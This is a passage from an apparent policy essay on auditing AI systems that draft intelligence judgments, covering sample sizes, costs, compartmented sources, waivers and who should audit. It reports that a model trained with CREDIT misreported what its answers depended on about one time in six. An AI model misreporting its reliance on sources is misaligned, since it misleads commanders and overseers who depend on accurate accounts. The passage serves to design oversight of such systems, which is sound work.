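Suppose the auditor counts a judgment as an error if the system omitted a key source, falsely named one or misreported its reliance on memory. If the true error rate were 5 percent, the chance of finding no errors in *n* judgments would be 0.95ⁿ. The auditor wants that chance to be below 5 percent:

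0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

An auditor needs at least 59 judgments without an error to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 5 percent, and at least 299 to conclude that it is below 1 percent.

Requiring a perfect score is hard on good systems, however. A system with a true error rate of 2 percent would get through 59 judgments without an error only 30 percent of the time. Larger samples can allow a few errors and still support the same conclusion:

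| Errors allowed | Judgments needed | Chance that a system with a 2 percent error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30 percent |
| 1 | 93 | 44 percent |
| 3 | 153 | 63 percent |

The auditor must choose a row before starting. Adding judgments until the system passes would make the 95 percent figure meaningless.

Systems that only state their sources, without testing whether their answers depend on them, would almost certainly fail. The small model trained with CREDIT misreported what its answers depended on about one time in six, and at that rate the chance of 59 clean judgments is roughly one in 30,000. Larger models with the same training might do better. For now, a system would probably have to run removal tests itself before naming a key source.

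A pass also applies only to the kind of judgment sampled. An agency that sampled 59 forecasts about ports would have no evidence about the same system's findings on military targets.

### Cost and delay

The number of runs for an audit is

runs = judgments × answers per set × (single sources + families + 2)

Each judgment takes 20 runs for each source, each family, the full set of documents and the empty set. With four sources and one family, as in the port example, that is 20 × 7 = 140 runs per judgment, or 8,260 for 59 judgments. With ten sources and three families, the total for 59 judgments is 17,700. Neutral versions of the questions would add 1,180 runs.

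If each run costs one dollar, the smaller audit would cost about $8,000. Auditors' time is probably the larger expense. If an auditor needs three hours per judgment to read the documents, trace their origins and settle doubtful answers, 59 judgments would take 177 hours, or more than a month of one person's work.

Delay matters more than cost when a commander needs an answer today. If each run takes one minute and the system can handle 20 at once, the 140 runs for the port judgment take seven minutes. With an agent that needs ten minutes per run, they would take 70 minutes. Agencies already accept longer waits. An analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination, sourcing checks or approval, according to a June 2026 article in The Cipher Brief.

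Tracing origins is harder to speed up. In a crisis, an agency could do the single removals and the run without documents, then send out the judgment with a warning that nobody has checked whether the sources share an origin. That check could follow within the 30 days that Directive 206 allows for reissuing urgent products. But before a decision that cannot be reversed, such as boarding a foreign ship, the commander should have the full result unless waiting is clearly more dangerous.

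Exceptions like this tend to spread. Directive 206 lets an agency request an exemption for a whole type of product if it expects mission-critical circumstances to consistently prevent compliance. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a new directive lets the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even the bans on particular uses. An enforceable standard needs narrower waivers. Each should cover one product, give a written reason, expire on a fixed date and go to the inspector general, who would publish the total number of waivers.

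### Sources the auditor may not see

Agencies restrict some secret sources to a short list of named people, a practice called compartmentation. An auditor who isn't on the list can't read the source or rerun the system with it.

The simplest solution is for someone inside the compartment to run the test and release only the score. The auditor would learn that a judgment had one withheld source, that the source was key, and that the system had named it. The auditor couldn't verify this, so the inspector general should have at least one person cleared to repeat some of the tests.

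Even a bare score can give clues about a withheld source. If thousands of readers learn that the port estimate depends on one withheld source, a careful reader may guess that the agency has an informant there. The June article in The Cipher Brief warns of a related danger, that an AI tool with wide access may write a summary that exposes sources its user isn't allowed to see. Versions for wider audiences could say "this judgment depends mainly on one source", which warns readers without describing the source. For the most sensitive sources, the agency may have to leave out even that statement.

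The audit sample should include compartmented judgments. If agencies could exclude them, the audit would miss many judgments that rest on a single human source, as the claim about Iraq's mobile weapons plants did. If nobody can run the test on a judgment, the auditor should count it as untested and publish the number of untested judgments.

### Human analysts and the same rule

Human analysts have never had to pass such a test. Congress has relied on less strict methods, such as training on avoiding political bias and the yearly surveys of analytic objectivity proposed in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

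The main reason to treat AI systems differently from analysts is that an auditor can rerun a system with a report removed from its inputs but can't make an analyst forget one. One system may also draft thousands of judgments, so a fault in it can affect far more of them than one analyst's habits can. The lack of a good test for analysts doesn't seem a strong reason not to test AI systems.

Requiring extra checks only for AI-drafted judgments could give an analyst in a hurry a reason to reword an AI draft and present it as original work. The auditor should therefore sample from the system's log, which shows where a judgment began, rather than rely on analysts to declare that they used AI.

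### Who should audit

Directive 505 leaves audits to the agency that uses the system, and requires only that the agency's own staff be able to review and verify the results. The agency is well placed to run the tests because it has the clearances, the documents and the model. But it has also paid for the system and built its work around it, so it has reasons to want the system to pass, and a vendor has an even stronger interest in that result.

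ODNI could reasonably define the test, since Directive 206 already makes it responsible for monitoring compliance. The intelligence community's inspector general would draw the sample, so the agency couldn't choose easy cases, and would rerun perhaps ten of the 59 judgments. Agency staff would do the rest of the work. The Pentagon's inspector general would need the same role for combatant commands such as Special Operations Command.

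Congress may strengthen some of these offices. The House Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and give its inspector general new authorities, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's office says in *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* that the Senate committee's version includes measures to make the agencies' use of AI more transparent and accountable, including in decisions with potentially lethal consequences. A source audit would fit those aims, but neither description mentions one.

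An auditor also needs some power over a system that fails. The agency should have to stop using the system for judgments that could lead to the use of force, and label its other judgments as untested until it passes. Readers of the judgments that failed should get a corrected source note. IALEIA sets a similar duty for analysts, who should tell recipients not to use information if they discover after release that it was collected inaccurately. A missing key source is usually less serious because the judgment may still be right, so a correction will often be enough.

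### Every product or a sample

Suppose an agency publishes 10,000 AI-drafted judgments a year and the system misstates its sources in 5 percent of them, producing 500 faulty notes. A random sample of 59 would contain about three, enough to show that the system has a problem, but readers would still receive the other 497. Testing every judgment would take 1.4 million runs at the port example's rate, plus far more people to trace origins than any agency is likely to hire.

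Testing a sample helps the official who decides whether the agency should keep using the system, because a failure affects everything the system writes, but it does very little for a commander considering a single assessment. If 200 of the 10,000 judgments could lead to the use of force, testing each of those would take 28,000 runs, which seems feasible.

Every AI-drafted key judgment should therefore come with the outputs in the table of duties, and with a plain label if nobody has run the removal test. The agency would test every judgment that could lead to the use of force before anyone acts on it, and audit a random sample of the rest. SCSP's proposal would similarly set explainability requirements according to the task and the risk. But it is hard to decide in advance which judgments could lead to the use of force. The false report about the Chinese ship began as an analyst's question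 about a cargo list, which few people would have put in that group.
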